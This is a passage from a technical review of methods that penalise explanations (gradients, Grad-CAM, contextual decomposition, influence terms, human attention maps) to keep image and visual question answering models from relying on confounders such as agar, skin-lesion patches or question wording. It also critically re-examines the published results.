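Ross and colleagues penalised gradients with respect to the input pixels. Schramowski and colleagues instead penalised gradients with respect to the last convolutional layer, which is the layer Grad-CAM uses:

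$$\text{right reasons} = \sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h_{nd}}\sum_k c_k\log p_{nk}\right)^2$$

Here $h_{nd}$ is a value in that layer for image $n$, $A_{nd}$ is the mask at the corresponding position, and $c_k$ is a weight for class $k$ that compensates for the shortage of healthy leaves. The cross-entropy also uses the weights $c_k$, and the rest of the loss is as before.

This penalty is related to the Grad-CAM map but doesn't act on it directly. Suppose a layer has one grid with two cells. The cell over the leaf has a value of 2 and a gradient of 1, and the cell over the agar has a value of 6 and a gradient of 0. The penalty is zero because the agar cell, which is the marked one, has no gradient. But Grad-CAM multiplies both values by the average gradient, 0.5, which gives 1 for the leaf and 3 for the agar. The heat map is brightest over the agar even though a small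 change to that cell would not affect the output.

Conversely, a network could have a perfect heat map and still use the background, because each cell in a late layer depends on a wide area of the image. A cell over the leaf can therefore contain information from the agar around it, so a test with altered backgrounds is necessary.

The researchers chose the penalty weight by looking at the resulting heat maps, which avoids tuning on confounded validation data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that selecting models by validation accuracy produced ones that relied heavily on the confounder. But choosing the weight by heat map also makes the improved heat maps weaker evidence, since the researchers selected for them.

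### Results on the leaves

The table gives balanced accuracy averaged over five splits of the data. The last two rows use test images in which the researchers replaced everything except the leaf with a uniform background.

| Test images | Labels only | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, original background | 89% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, original background | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, average of the non-leaf areas | 81% | 87% |
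| Hyperspectral, average of the whole images | 50% | 82% |

The correction worked fairly well for the hyperspectral network. Its heat maps now covered nearly the whole leaf for healthy samples and small, specific areas for inoculated ones, including disease spots the network had not used before. The network could still classify leaves that had no visible symptoms.

The correction did not work for the colour network. The researchers tried penalty weights from 0.1 to 1,000, and none gave acceptable heat maps in all five splits. They point out that the corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths outside the visible range, which the colour images lack. A penalty can discourage a network from using the agar, but it can't add information that is missing from the leaf's pixels. In the university's announcement, *Trust in AI but not blindly* (2020), Hänßler wrote that detection fell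 only slightly and the system now drew the right conclusions for the right reasons, but this applies only to the hyperspectral network.

There was no set of leaf images without the confounder, so accuracy on images with altered backgrounds is the main evidence that the network itself changed. The size of the improvement depends heavily on which replacement background is used. But switching between the two replacements changed the uncorrected network's accuracy by 31 points and the corrected network's by only 5, so the corrected network was much less sensitive to the background.

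The corrected classifier may still have used the agar to some extent. Its accuracy fell from 95% to 87% or 82% when the background changed, but this could also be because the images looked unfamiliar. Swapping the agar between healthy and inoculated samples would have been a better test, because it breaks the agar's link with the label while keeping the backgrounds realistic. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) similarly uses test sets in which the link between confounder and label is unchanged, absent or reversed.

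### Why a sound correction can lower accuracy

The correction lowered the hyperspectral network's score on the original images by four points. This is not necessarily a bad sign, because the agar is useful evidence wherever it is still correlated with the label.

Suppose one classifier uses only the agar and another uses only visible spots, which half of the diseased leaves have. On the laboratory images, the first classifies every leaf correctly. The second recognises all the healthy leaves and half of the diseased ones, so its balanced accuracy is 75%. On leaves without agar, the first can only guess, so its balanced accuracy falls to 50%, while the second stays at 75%. The second classifier would therefore be better in the field, even though it scores 25 points lower on the laboratory images.

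The same thing happened when the researchers tested the data route on the clothing images with decoy squares from Teso and Kersting's experiment. Three counterexamples per image lowered accuracy on the training images from 97% to 92%, and the gradient penalty lowered it to 89%, but both greatly raised accuracy on the test images. The researchers considered counterexamples equally valid for the leaves but did not try them on the leaves, so the study doesn't compare the two routes on real scientific data.

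A fall in accuracy can also mean that the correction damaged the model. Schramowski and colleagues, this time penalising input gradients, corrected for the source tag in a five-class subset of the PASCAL VOC photographs. The heat maps no longer highlighted the tag, but test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. If horses make up about a fifth of the subset and a fifth of the horse photographs carry the tag, as in the full collection, only about 4% of the test images have it. Misclassifying all of them would not explain a five-point loss. The penalty probably also interfered with learning other features, though some of the difference may be chance. Without a test on altered photographs, it is hard to tell whether the corrected model was better overall.

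Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, showed that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the feature occurs equally often with every label. Removing it can also make a model more vulnerable to other spurious features. The problem arises in models with enough parameters to fit the training data in many ways, where removing one feature changes which solution training finds.

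A small linear example shows how. Let the correct answer be $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, and let a third feature be $s = z_1 + 2z_2$, which has no effect of its own on $y$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. If training picks the weights that fit this example with the smallest sum of squares, it gives a weight of 1 to $z_1$ and 1 to $s$. The prediction is then $z_1 + s = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, which is correct for every input.

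Without $s$, training gives $z_1$ a weight of 2 and $z_2$ a weight of zero. For an input with $z_1 = 0$ and $z_2 = 1$, the model then predicts 0 instead of 2, because $s$ had carried information about $z_2$ that the training example lacked. But if $s$ were $z_1 - 2z_2$, the model trained with $s$ would predict −2 for that input, and removing $s$ would reduce the error.

The leaf classifier's higher scores with replaced backgrounds suggest that most of the four-point loss came from no longer using the shortcut. The correction may still have done some damage. When Heo and colleagues later applied a gradient penalty to the same kind of images, the heat maps stayed on the leaf but covered only a small part of it, which they attribute to excessive smoothing.

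### Removing the background before training

The researchers had a mask for every leaf, so in a supplementary experiment they also tried replacing the backgrounds and training on the altered images. They did the equivalent for the clothing by training on images without decoys.

| Test images | Confounder removed before training | Corrected by penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves, background replaced | 86% | 82% |
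| Leaves, original background | 56% | 95% |
| Clothing without decoys | 85% | 84% |
| Clothing with decoys | 76% | 85% |

Removing the background worked slightly better when the test images had the same treatment, but accuracy collapsed on the original images because the network had never seen real agar and had not learned to ignore it. The penalty is more practical in that it needs masks only during training. But if software can find the leaf automatically, developers can replace the background of new images too, and the simpler method is at least as good. The 95% on original images is also partly ambiguous, since any remaining use of the agar would raise it.

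### Rewarding the relevant region

The researchers also tested a loss that tells the network where to look, using photographs of elephants, giraffes, cats, dogs and trucks from the MSCOCO collection. These images had no known confounder, and the masks were the collection's own object outlines. The mask $A$ has 1 for relevant positions, the opposite of the usual convention here, and −1 for irrelevant ones. The penalty is the squared difference between the mask and the Grad-CAM map $e$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

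$$\sum_{n,d}(A_{nd} - e_{nd})^2$$

Ross and colleagues objected that nobody knows how large a relevant gradient should be. Rescaling partly addresses this, because the target now concerns only relative brightness. The loss still pushes the network to use the whole object, though part of it may be enough. It also pushes harder against irrelevant regions. At a brightness of 0.5, a relevant position adds 0.25 to the loss, while an irrelevant one adds 2.25 and has a slope three times as steep.

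The resulting heat maps covered more of each object. To test whether the maps highlighted useful features, the researchers replaced each map's highest-ranked pixels with average values and trained new networks on the altered images. Accuracy fell further when the pixels were chosen using the new maps than when they were chosen using the original ones, so the new maps had highlighted more informative pixels. This is unsurprising, because training had fitted the new maps to the objects' outlines.

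In a second test, the researchers checked whether the maps reflected what each network used. They removed the highest-ranked pixels from the test images without retraining. The network trained on the outlines lost much more accuracy than the original network, while removing random pixels affected both about equally. They conclude that its maps were more faithful. That is plausible, but when a map covers the whole object, removing its highest-ranked pixels also removes more of the object, which would hurt almost any classifier. Testing each network with the other's maps would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

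## Skin lesions and everyday photographs: choosing the explanation to penalise

A gradient penalty limits how strongly the output responds to a small change in each marked feature. But in a photograph the confounder is often a whole object, and a network may respond to its colour or shape more than to any single pixel. Researchers have therefore penalised other kinds of explanation. The choice of explanation affects which kinds of reliance the penalty can detect, how much computing it takes, and how precisely people have to mark the images.

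### Coloured patches beside benign lesions

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes close-up photographs of skin lesions for training software to recognise cancer. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses 21,654 of them, 19,372 of benign lesions and 2,282 of malignant ones. About half of the benign images include a colourful patch, similar to a sticking plaster, and none of the malignant ones do. A network can therefore rule out cancer in those images by finding the patch, but it might also call a cancer benign if someone had stuck a patch beside it.

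Software can mark these patches because their colour differs from that of skin. Rieger and colleagues used a standard program to divide each photograph into segments of similar pixels, and a patch usually formed its own segment. They marked the segments whose average colour was far from a typical Caucasian skin tone. This rule produced masks for thousands of images without anyone drawing an outline, but on darker skin it could mark the skin itself as a patch. Friedrich and colleagues note that the dataset contains only Europeans with lighter skin.

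### Separating the patch from the rest of the image

Rieger and colleagues based their penalty on contextual decomposition, which gives a single score to a group of features. The method was first used to explain text models, and *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) extended it to image networks. It splits every value inside the network into a part $\beta$ from the group and a part $\gamma$ from everything else, and the two always add up to the original value.

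The split starts at the input, where $\beta$ contains the marked pixels and $\gamma$ the others, and continues layer by layer. A layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$ transforms each part separately and divides the bias in proportion to their sizes:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = W\beta + \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\,b$$

The formula for $\gamma$ is the same with the two parts exchanged. Many layers then set negative values to zero, so the new $\beta$ is $\max(0, \beta)$ and the new $\gamma$ is the layer's actual output minus the new $\beta$. Max-pooling keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, along with that value's $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

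Suppose one unit receives 3 from the patch and −1 from the rest of the image, and has a bias of 2. Splitting the bias three to one gives the patch a part of 4.5 and the rest a part of −0.5, which sum to the unit's output of 4.

A second unit, with no bias, receives 2 from the patch and −3 from the rest. The total is negative, so the unit's output is zero. A small change to the patch wouldn't change that, so a gradient penalty would be zero here. Contextual decomposition gives the patch a score of 2 and the rest −2. The patch's score is useful because the patch would affect the output in another image where the rest contributed only −1.

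The method cannot detect that a network relies on the marked pixels if they all have a stored value of zero, because $\beta$ is then zero in the first layer and stays zero throughout the network. Which colour is stored as zero depends on how the software rescales the image.

Rieger and colleagues call their method contextual decomposition explanation penalization, or CDEP. It adds the following penalty to the usual classification loss:

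$$\lambda \sum_{n,S} \left\| \beta(x_{n,S}) - t_{n,S} \right\|_1$$

Here $S$ is a group of features in image $n$, such as the patch, and $t$ is the score that the group should have. For a patch, the target is zero. The vertical bars mean the sum of absolute differences, and $\lambda$ again sets the strength of the penalty. (Before comparing the scores with their targets, the method passes them through a softmax, which turns them into shares that add up to 1.)

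Scoring groups of pixels allows corrections that can't be expressed as a mask on single pixels. In one test, Rieger and colleagues gave each handwritten digit its own colour in the training images and inverted the colours in the test images. An uncorrected network scored 0.2%. A single pixel shows colour but no shape, so they used CDEP to penalise the contributions of pixels taken one at a time, leaving the network free to use combinations. Accuracy rose to 31.0%, which is still poor, while the gradient penalty left it at 0.2%. On the decoy digits, where the confounder is a plain square in a corner, the gradient penalty scored slightly higher than CDEP, at 99.0% compared with 97.2%.

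CDEP computes its scores in the forward direction, so training doesn't have to differentiate a derivative. Developers can also freeze the early layers of a network and correct only the last ones, which is where the savings that Rieger and colleagues emphasise mainly come from. When the whole network was training on decoy digits, however, one pass through the data took 17.1 seconds with CDEP, compared with 11.2 for the gradient penalty and 4.7 without a penalty. CDEP also used about 50% more memory than the gradient penalty.

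### Lesion results with and without patches

For the lesions, Rieger and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its final layers. The table shows AUC and F1. AUC is the probability that the network gives a random malignant image a higher cancer score than a random benign one. F1 combines the share of cancers found with the share of cancer diagnoses that are correct.

| Training | AUC, no patches | F1, no patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
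|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Labels only, patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP did best on every measure, and the differences between its three runs were small. But simply deleting the patched images from the training set, which needs no new loss function, achieved most of the same gain in F1. CDEP scored 0.01 higher in AUC and 0.02 higher in F1 than this simpler method.

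The poor result for the gradient penalty is weak evidence against it. Memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and a low learning rate, and they couldn't try many settings. Heo and colleagues later compared the two penalties on lesions and found almost the same worst-group accuracy.

All the networks had a higher AUC when the test set included patched images, which may be easier to classify. The network that had never seen a patch in training improved by 0.05, as much as the CDEP network and almost as much as the one trained on all the labels, so the increase doesn't show that the other networks were still using the patch. Neither test set contained a cancer with a patch beside it, so the table doesn't show how often the shortcut would make a network miss a cancer.

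An independent test by Friedrich and colleagues raises a more serious doubt about CDEP. They supplied arbitrary masks that marked neither the decoy square nor the digit, which should have had no effect. CDEP still raised accuracy on the decoy digits by 17.8 points, compared with 18.2 with correct masks. On the decoy clothing images, it gained 12.2 points with arbitrary masks and 18.4 with correct ones. Some of the benefit evidently doesn't depend on what the person marked. The softmax is one possible reason, because the marked group's share can fall when the score for the rest of the image rises, even if the network relies on the group as much as before. In Friedrich and colleagues' wider comparison, CDEP did not improve accuracy on lesions without patches.

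Removing one confounder also leaves others in place. Doctors often lay a ruler beside a lesion they believe to be cancerous. In a rough count, Rieger and colleagues found rulers or other measuring tools in 13% of malignant images and 5% of benign ones. Networks trained with and without CDEP both learned to use them. Friedrich and colleagues found another possible confounder, the dark corners of some photographs, in the heat maps of a network already corrected for patches. Correcting a network may therefore take several rounds of inspection, each with a new mask.

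### Penalising a feature's influence on training

An input gradient treats the trained model as fixed and describes how its prediction would change with the input. An influence function instead estimates how the model itself would change if a training example had been slightly different. Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, combined the two in one penalty:

$$\lambda \sum_{n,d} \left(A_{nd}\, I_{nd}\, g_{nd}\right)^2, \qquad I_{nd} = \sum_i \frac{\partial^2 \ell_n}{\partial x_{nd}\,\partial \theta_i}$$

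As before, $A$ is the mask, $g$ is the input gradient, $\theta_i$ is one of the model's parameters and $\ell_n$ is the loss on example $n$. Training adjusts each parameter according to the derivative of the loss with respect to it. The second derivative, $I$, measures how much this adjustment depends on feature $d$. The penalty is therefore large when a marked feature affects both the prediction and what the model learns from the example.

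A full influence function also multiplies by the inverse of the Hessian, a table of second derivatives for every pair of parameters. For a network with a million parameters, the table would have a trillion entries. Shao and colleagues replace the inverse with the identity matrix, which leaves the other factor unchanged. The result describes the feature's effect on one training step more than its effect on the finished model.

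The new penalty multiplies by the input gradient, so it has the same blind spot as the old one at a predicted probability of 0.5. The printed formula would also penalise features that the model should favour, because Shao and colleagues mark these with −1 in the mask and squaring removes the sign. Their software presumably treats these features differently.

Training is slower with the influence penalty because it requires third derivatives, while the gradient penalty requires only second derivatives. Shao and colleagues report a modest difference for a tiny network on the decoy digits, nine minutes compared with seven, and their method needed fewer passes through the data. With a larger network, Friedrich and colleagues measured 1,009 seconds for the influence penalty, 492 for the gradient penalty and 96 without either. They also had to cap the influence penalty to stop training from breaking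 down. Its weight is hard to guess in advance, since Shao and colleagues used values from a billionth to 100 million in different experiments.

They used photographs of horses and dogs from PASCAL VOC, where the source tag is the confounder, and the colour images of sugar beet leaves. They tested each network on two altered versions of the images. One randomised the marked confounder, so accuracy should stay high. The other randomised everything else, so accuracy should fall towards the 50% expected from guessing.

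| Test images | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Influence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and dogs, tag area randomised | 71% | 81% | 84% |
| Horses and dogs, only tag area intact | 74% | 65% | 76% |
| Leaves, background randomised | 50% | 54% | 62% |
| Leaves, only background intact | 70% | 54% | 51% |

The leaf results favour the influence penalty. On colour images, where Schramowski and colleagues' correction had failed, the penalty removed almost all the benefit of seeing only the background. It also raised accuracy based on the leaf by 12 points, but only to 62%, which is still low.

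The horse results are less convincing than Shao and colleagues suggest. The influence penalty gave the best accuracy when the tag area was randomised, but the network trained with it also scored 76% when only that area was intact, slightly more than the uncorrected network. It had apparently learned to use the animals better while still relying on the tag. The gradient penalty reduced reliance on the tag area more, even though its heat maps overlapped less with the horses.

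### Boxes in place of outlines

Outlining objects exactly takes much longer than drawing boxes around them. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) tested whether boxes are good enough, using everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC and MSCOCO. Each photograph can contain several classes of object, and the mask for each class is 1 inside its boxes and 0 outside (the opposite of this report's usual convention). To save time, they corrected the explanation for only one randomly chosen class per image during training.

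They compared four losses:

- The energy loss rewards the network for having a larger share of its positive attribution inside the box.
- The L1 loss measures the difference between the heat map and the mask at every pixel.
- Per-pixel cross-entropy rewards attribution inside the box and ignores what happens outside it.
- RRR* squares the attribution outside the box, extending the penalty of Ross and colleagues to other attribution methods.

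The energy score and the L1 loss treat background inside the box differently. Suppose an image has four cells, three of them inside the box, but the bird fills only one. A heat map of 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere gets a perfect energy score because all the attribution is inside the box. The L1 loss averages 0.5 per cell because its target is also 1 for the other two cells in the box. It therefore pushes the network to highlight background as well as the bird.

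The experiments supported this reasoning. The energy loss gave the best compromise between classification and the share of attribution inside the box. The L1 loss gave the best overlap between heat map and box, which is what it trains for. On the test images that also had exact outlines, the energy loss concentrated more of the attribution within the box on the object itself.

Rao and colleagues also tried several explanations. Three were Grad-CAM, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. A fourth came from B-cos networks, which are designed to express each prediction as a sum of contributions from the pixels. Penalising any of them at the last layer worked well. At the pixel level, B-cos networks did best, with 71.7% of the attribution inside the boxes and an F1 score of 79.4%. The highest share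 for an ordinary network was 55.8%, with an F1 score of 69.0%. Penalising a middle layer of the B-cos network instead gave similar pixel-level maps and made training 1.7 times as fast.

When Rao and colleagues enlarged the boxes by 10%, 25% and 50% during training, results hardly changed with the energy loss but became markedly worse with the L1 loss. The oversized masks that did harm in the tests by Ghitu and colleagues marked irrelevant regions, so they penalised part of the object, whereas an oversized box around a relevant region only leaves some of the background unpenalised.

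Boxes on 10% of the PASCAL VOC training images worked about as well as boxes on all of them. With boxes on only 1% of the images (25 photographs), the share of attribution inside the boxes rose by up to 23 points and F1 fell by 0.3.

These figures mostly describe heat maps, which the losses train directly. Classification sometimes improved by 1.4 points, but more often there was a trade-off, because the test photographs had the same typical surroundings as the training ones.

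The test with a planted correlation gives better evidence about what the networks relied on. Rao and colleagues used a version of Waterbirds in which every training image shows a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. With boxes on 1% of the images, the energy loss raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 43.4% to 56.1%, and the L1 loss raised it to 51.1%. Even 56.1% is only slightly better than guessing between two answers. Rao and colleagues could not have trained on the worst group, as Sagawa and colleagues did, because the training set has no waterbirds on land.

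They then reversed the task, asking the network to classify the background and treating everything outside the box as relevant. The energy loss raised worst-group accuracy from 56.6% to 62.8%. The same photographs could support either rule, and the marks moved the network towards the intended one.

### Vision transformers and automatic masks

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and repeatedly exchange information between them. Rao and colleagues also tested a small B-cos transformer, and the energy loss again concentrated attribution in the boxes best.

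*Learning from the Right Regions* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) supports the same approach with larger transformers. The study used 15,000 chest X-rays in which radiologists had drawn boxes around 14 kinds of abnormality. For each abnormality in an image, Faruqui and Dubey penalised the share of strong Grad-CAM attribution that fell outside that abnormality's boxes. They didn't reward the network for filling a box, because a rectangle around a lesion also contains healthy tissue.

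The next table compares training without the penalty to training with it at full strength. Mean average precision summarises how well the network ranks images for each abnormality.

| Network | Attribution inside the boxes | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 (convolutional) | 14.0% → 62.5% | 0.635 → 0.669 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.2% → 55.1% | 0.506 → 0.575 |
| ViT-B/32 | 6.0% → 40.3% | 0.539 → 0.535 |
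| Swin-B | 9.5% → 57.0% | 0.621 → 0.666 |

The heat maps changed far more than the classifications, as they had with everyday photographs. Each setting was run only once, so the smaller differences in precision could be due to chance. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the experiment doesn't show whether the networks would classify X-rays from another hospital more accurately.

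*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) tested pretrained transformers on unfamiliar images, using a method that didn't require anyone to mark images by hand. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, listed visible features of each class, such as a bird's wings and long beak, and another program located those features in 1,500 training images. The method then adjusted the transformer to place more relevance on these regions and less elsewhere, while keeping its original predictions.

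On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that standard models tend to misclassify, the accuracy of one transformer rose from 16.1% to 26.1%. With human-made outlines of the whole object instead, it rose to 24.1%. Elisha and colleagues conclude that features are better guides than outlines, but the gap is small. They report 24.1%, 26.1% and 27.8% in different tables for the same model and method on this dataset, so variation between experiments could explain the gap. The improvement over the original model is much larger, and it was about the same for classes not included in the 1,500 images.

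Nearly all of that improvement came from penalising relevance outside the regions. Accuracy on ImageNet-A was 19.1% without this penalty and 24.1% without the reward for relevance inside the regions. The reward raised accuracy on drawings and other artistic images by one or two points. These results support the earlier preference for penalising wrong reasons, at least when misleading backgrounds are the main problem.

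Plain gradient penalties seem less effective on transformers. On images with rotated objects, the gradient penalty raised the same transformer's accuracy from 40.3% to 44.8%, while the new method raised it to 52.2%. Elisha and colleagues argue that input gradients are unstable in transformers, and they instead use an attribution designed for attention layers. The choice of attribution mattered less within their own method, where switching to Grad-CAM lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A by only two points.

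Exact outlines matter more when the loss rewards the network for covering the whole object. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average attribution inside the outline from the average outside it and trains the network to minimise the result. The paper compares human-checked outlines with rough regions produced by CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text. On photographs of pets, a transformer's heat maps overlapped the true outlines by 80.2% after training on outlines and by 3.2% after training on CLIP's regions. The comparison favours the outlines because they were both the training target and the test. Classification was comparable or better, but accuracy did not differ as much as the maps did.

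Better heat maps are an especially uncertain sign of progress in transformers because explanation methods can contradict each other. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Barekatain and colleagues that found substantial disagreement between methods on medical images. The 2026 paper also notes that knowing where a model attended doesn't identify the component that caused its answer. A correction that improves one kind of map may leave that component unchanged.

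In this recent work, vision-language models mostly help to make the masks, and the corrections are used to train ordinary image classifiers. Classifiers built on vision-language models can also need correction. In a case study of skin lesions, *From What to How* (2025) found that training a simple classifier on CLIP's image features can amplify hidden spurious correlations. Classifying the images by comparing them with text descriptions was more robust and required neither masks nor an explanation penalty.

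## Human attention maps in visual question answering, and what random maps achieved

The wording of a question about a photograph often suggests the likely answer, so a model can use the wording as a shortcut and do well while hardly using the image. In 2019, two research groups trained visual question answering models to rely on the image regions that people use, and both reported large gains. A third group then got the same gains with regions chosen at random.

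### A test with different usual answers

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question and picks an answer from a long list. Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, point out that about 40% of the training questions beginning "what sport" have the answer "tennis". This makes the opening words of the question a confounder, so models tend to answer "tennis" whatever the image shows.

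Ordinary test questions do not expose this shortcut because they have the same usual answers as the training questions. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) therefore introduced VQA-CP ("changing priors"), which re-splits the existing VQA dataset so that the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test. For example, the most common sport might be "tennis" in the training set and "volleyball" in the test set. Every existing model in the paper's comparison did much worse on the new split.

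Both 2019 methods built on UpDn. In this model, an object detector finds regions in the photograph and represents each as a list of numbers. The network then gives each region an attention weight based on the question, takes the weighted average of the lists, and combines the result with the question to produce an answer. UpDn scored about 63% on the ordinary split and 39% on VQA-CP.

### Ranking regions as people do

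*Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used attention maps from an earlier project in which people saw a question and a blurred photograph, and sharpened parts of the photograph until they could answer. The maps covered 40,554 question-image pairs, about 6% of the dataset.

HINT, short for human importance-aware network tuning, first turns each map into one score per region:

$$s = \frac{E_{\text{in}}}{E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}}}$$

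Here $E_{\text{in}}$ is the map's average value inside the region and $E_{\text{out}}$ its average outside. The network's own score for a region, $\alpha$, is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the numbers describing that region. The two kinds of score have different scales, so HINT compares only their order:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{\text{misranked pairs}} |\alpha_r - \alpha_{r'}| + \lambda \times \text{answer loss}$$

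Suppose the question is about the colour of some bananas. The human scores are 0.9 for the bananas, 0.5 for the market stall and 0.2 for the wall, while the network's scores are 1, 3 and 2. The network ranks the bananas below both the stall and the wall, which adds 2 and 1 to the loss. It ranks the stall above the wall, as people do, so that pair adds nothing. Using ranks also avoids setting a target size for relevant gradients.

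HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%, and on the ordinary split from 62.9% to 63.4%. Applying the same ranking loss to the attention weights instead of the gradients left VQA-CP accuracy at 39.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that later layers can ignore a region even when its attention weight is high. When they hid regions one at a time, the effect on the answer had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights.

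"Taking a HINT" presents the gain as evidence that the model now based its answers on the right parts of the image. The rank correlation between the network's region scores and the human maps rose from −0.09 to 0.18. In a separate test on image captions, people judged the HINT model's heat maps more reasonable in 49.9% of cases and the original model's in 33.1%.

### Criticising the wrong answers

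Wu and Mooney noticed that a model can use the right region and still give the wrong answer. When asked what a man was eating, UpDn answered "hot dog", a common answer in training, even though the region that most influenced this answer was the banana in his hand.

Their self-critical method has two added losses. For each question, it starts with a set of six objects that probably matter. One loss penalises the model when the correct answer is more sensitive to an object outside the set than to the most influential object inside it, $v^*$. The other considers up to five wrong answers that the model prefers to the correct one:

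$$\sum_{a} w(a)\,\left[S(a, v^*) - S(a_{\text{correct}}, v^*)\right]$$

$S$ is an answer's sensitivity to an object, again computed as a sum of gradients. The weight $w$ is small for answers with similar meanings, such as "cow" and "cattle". If "hot dog" has a sensitivity of 3 to the banana and "banana" has a sensitivity of 2, the difference of 1 adds to the loss.

The method reached 49.2% on VQA-CP with the human attention maps and 49.5% with objects taken from people's written explanations. But it reached 48.5% with objects named in the question or answer, which required no human marks. These automatic sets contained just over half of the objects in the human ones. In hindsight, the similar scores suggested that the human marks contributed little.

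### The same gain from random regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, retrained both methods with three kinds of deliberately bad marks. For irrelevant marks, they replaced each human score $s$ with $1 - s$, so the model learned to favour the regions people had ignored. For fixed random marks, they gave each region a random score between 0 and 1 and kept it throughout training. For changing random marks, they drew new scores on every pass through the data. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

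| Method and marks | VQA-CP, training | VQA-CP, test | Ordinary split |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, no marks | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT, human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, irrelevant | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| HINT, fixed random | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| HINT, changing random | 71.9% | 48.1% | 59.4% |
| Self-critical, human | 75.9% | 49.1% | 61.3% |
| Self-critical, irrelevant | 75.7% | 49.2% | 59.1% |
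| Self-critical, fixed random | 70.0% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
| Self-critical, changing random | 69.6% | 49.2% | 61.5% |

On the VQA-CP test, the methods added eight or nine points, but switching between good and bad marks changed the result by at most 0.2 points. Statistical tests found no significant difference between the two. This doesn't prove that the marks were equivalent, but the differences were tiny compared with the gain that the marks were supposed to explain. Models trained on good and bad marks were also both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions.

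Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation: the added loss keeps the model from fitting the training data so closely, which makes it memorise the usual answers less. Results by type of question support this. "No" is a more common answer than "yes" in the training data but less common in the test data. HINT raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 41.1% to 65.2% with human marks and to 66.9% with fixed random ones. On the "other" questions, which are neither yes/no nor about numbers, accuracy went from 47.2% to 47.5% with human marks and to 46.9% with random ones.

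A model can make such a gain without using the image any better. Suppose 80% of the yes/no answers are "no" in the training set and 20% are "no" in the test set. A model that always answers "no" scores 20% on the test, and one that flips a coin scores 50%.

HINT's formula suggests how random marks could act as a regulariser. When the ranking changes randomly on every pass, each pair of regions is in the wrong order half the time, so the expected loss is half the sum of the differences between each pair's scores. In the banana example, that is half of 2 + 1 + 1, or 2. The model can reduce this loss only by making its sensitivity to the regions more equal, regardless of where people looked.

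To test their explanation, Shrestha and colleagues replaced the marks with a crude penalty that pushes the score of every answer, including the correct one, towards zero. The model reached 48.9% on VQA-CP when they applied the penalty to a fixed 1% of the training data. A similar gain is therefore possible without any marks, though this result does not establish exactly how it arises. If the data support an answer with probability $q$ and the penalty has weight $\lambda$, the score that minimises the total loss is $q/(1+\lambda)$. The penalty shrinks all scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged, so a flexible model trained to convergence would give the same answers with or without it. The benefit presumably comes from changes during the short fine-tuning.

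### What is left of the original claim

HINT did improve results on VQA-CP, but this does not show that human attention maps helped the model answer. Its small gain on the ordinary split is also doubtful, because it came from fine-tuning on the whole training set. When Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned only on questions with maps, accuracy fell by about three points.

Shrestha and colleagues' tests on VQA-CP partly support the claim that HINT changes what the model is sensitive to. The rank correlation with human maps was 0.01 for UpDn, 0.10 for HINT with human marks and about 0.05 for HINT with random marks. But even with human marks, the most influential region was not among the three most relevant for 70% of HINT's correct answers. The self-critical method did worse, at 80%, and its correlation with human maps was higher when it was trained with irrelevant marks than with human ones.

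The self-critical results also varied by question type, which the overall averages don't show. Human marks scored higher than random marks on "other" questions (48.0% against 45.1%) but lower on yes/no questions (70.3% against 74.7%). The human marks may therefore have carried some useful information, but 48.0% is less than a point above the model with no marks.

Shrestha and colleagues' weakest argument is about training accuracy. They say that a model that really used the image would improve on both training and test data, so they treat the fall in training accuracy as evidence against these methods. But training accuracy can also fall when a model gives up a shortcut that works in training, as the sugar beet example showed. The results with random marks are much better evidence.

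The choice of test is part of the problem. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) says that researchers had designed almost all the published methods to do well on VQA-CP's test set. It calls this an example of Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. Wu and Mooney, for instance, compared loss weights on the test questions and used the best setting for their headline result.

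### Methods that fail with random marks

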